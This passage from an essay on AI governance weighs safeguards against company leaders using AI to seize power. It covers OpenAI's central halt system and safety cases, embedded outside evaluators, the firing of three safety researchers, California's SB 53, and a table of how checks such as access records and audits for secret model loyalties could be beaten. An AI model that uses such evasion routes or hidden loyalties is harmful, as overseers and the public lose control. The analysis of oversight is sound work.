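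Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September essay on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. That is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but not to reject evaluators with legal powers. Evaluators don't need to know whether the company's chief executive is sincere if they can see its records and it can't dismiss them.

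### OpenAI's halt powers and safety cases

OpenAI tightened its controls after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated computers alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training models without internet access and a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

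Outsiders could check that claim by timing an unannounced drill. But OpenAI built the system mainly to control AI, and how well it protects against a dangerous leader depends on who can order a halt. If the leader alone controls it, he can halt everyone's work except his own. The system would protect the public much better if a board member or a government inspector could also order a halt, and if nobody could restart the work alone.

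OpenAI has also begun asking for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Airlines and nuclear power plants use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI. A safety case gives critics specific claims to challenge, so it is better than a promise to be careful. It would help against coups only if it had to cover misuse by the company's own leaders, for instance by showing that no executive could secretly retrain a model.

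In November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, talking to employees and publishing the results.

### Who will speak up?

The procedures for talking to employees came just over five weeks after a dispute about such conversations. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking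 out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs to stop staff from giving away secrets, and an employee with good intentions can break a reasonable rule. But whichever account is true, a researcher deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a problem will think about what happened to these three. Clear rules agreed in advance about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company and its staff.

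The law offers only partial protection. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred frontier AI companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and has required the largest companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to private evaluators such as METR, although their staff may be the outsiders an engineer knows best.

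Whistleblowers are especially valuable against a leader because they may see what he does before any auditor arrives. They can also explain records, for example by revealing that the leader ordered an innocent-looking change to the training code. But if AI systems do all the work on a secret project, there may be no human witness to report it.

### How these checks compare with a lie test

| Check | Can anyone measure its errors? | How could someone prepare to beat it? | Does it reach the head of the company? |
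|---|---|---|---|
| Lie test | So far, only on volunteers | Learn a countermeasure | Only if he agrees to take it |
| Staff vetting | Hardly at all | Hide problems and behave well | Seldom, because his own staff run it |
| Two-person approval | Yes, with planted requests | Recruit or fool the approver | Yes, if he can't make exceptions for himself |
| Access records | Yes, with staged breaches | Find an unrecorded route | Yes, if outsiders hold a copy |
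| Audit for secret loyalties | Partly, with models altered on purpose | Hide the loyalty better than testers do | Yes, because auditors examine the model he controls |
| Outside evaluators | Partly, by planting problems for them to find | Withhold evidence | Yes, if the law guarantees their access |
| Whistleblower channel | Hardly at all | Tell as few people as possible | Yes, if reports bypass management |

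Staff vetting does little better than a lie test in this comparison, and it has the same problem of trying to predict who will cause harm. Two-person approval and access records can be measured best. Their test results should also carry over to real life better than a lie test's, because copying a file leaves the same record whether a tester or a thief does it. In a lie test, a frightened liar's brain may not behave like a volunteer's. A staged breach can still give misleading results if the real thief is cleverer than the tester.

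A false alarm from records is also easier to resolve than one from a lie test. If the records flag an engineer for copying a model at midnight, she can point to the request she was working on and the colleague who approved it. Someone who wrongly fails a lie test has no similar evidence to show.

Preparing to beat these checks usually involves other people or leaves evidence. A person can practise a mental technique alone, but to collude he has to approach a colleague, who may report him. Collusion is therefore harder than passing a test, but the Montana launch officers managed it on a large scale, probably because none of them thought they were doing serious harm.

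### When leaders change the rules

A chief executive can often remove the checks on his power. He could appoint loyal approvers, narrow what the auditors see or announce that an emergency requires faster decisions. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of its proposed safeguards while trying to seize power. It still expects the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially, partly because they could prevent a tempting opportunity from arising. It also notes that a leader acting alone cannot remove government oversight or contract terms that the technology itself enforces.

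Dismantling a safeguard is also visible to other people, such as the evaluators who are sent home, whereas a leader can change his mind about democracy without anyone knowing. Governments and customers could decide beforehand how to respond, for example by suspending contracts with any company that expels its evaluators or stops sharing its access records. A company could also announce in advance which changes would need the consent of an outside body.

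This only works while outsiders still have some power over the company. Forethought wants the safeguards in place before AI systems can give meaningful help with a coup, because a leader who already commands such systems may no longer care whether anyone notices. Evaluators also can't inspect a model they don't know exists. Daley notes that large training runs are fairly visible because they need so many chips and so much electricity, so governments could look for undeclared ones. But a model may gain new abilities without another large run, and a leader who copied an existing model might need far less equipment to use it.
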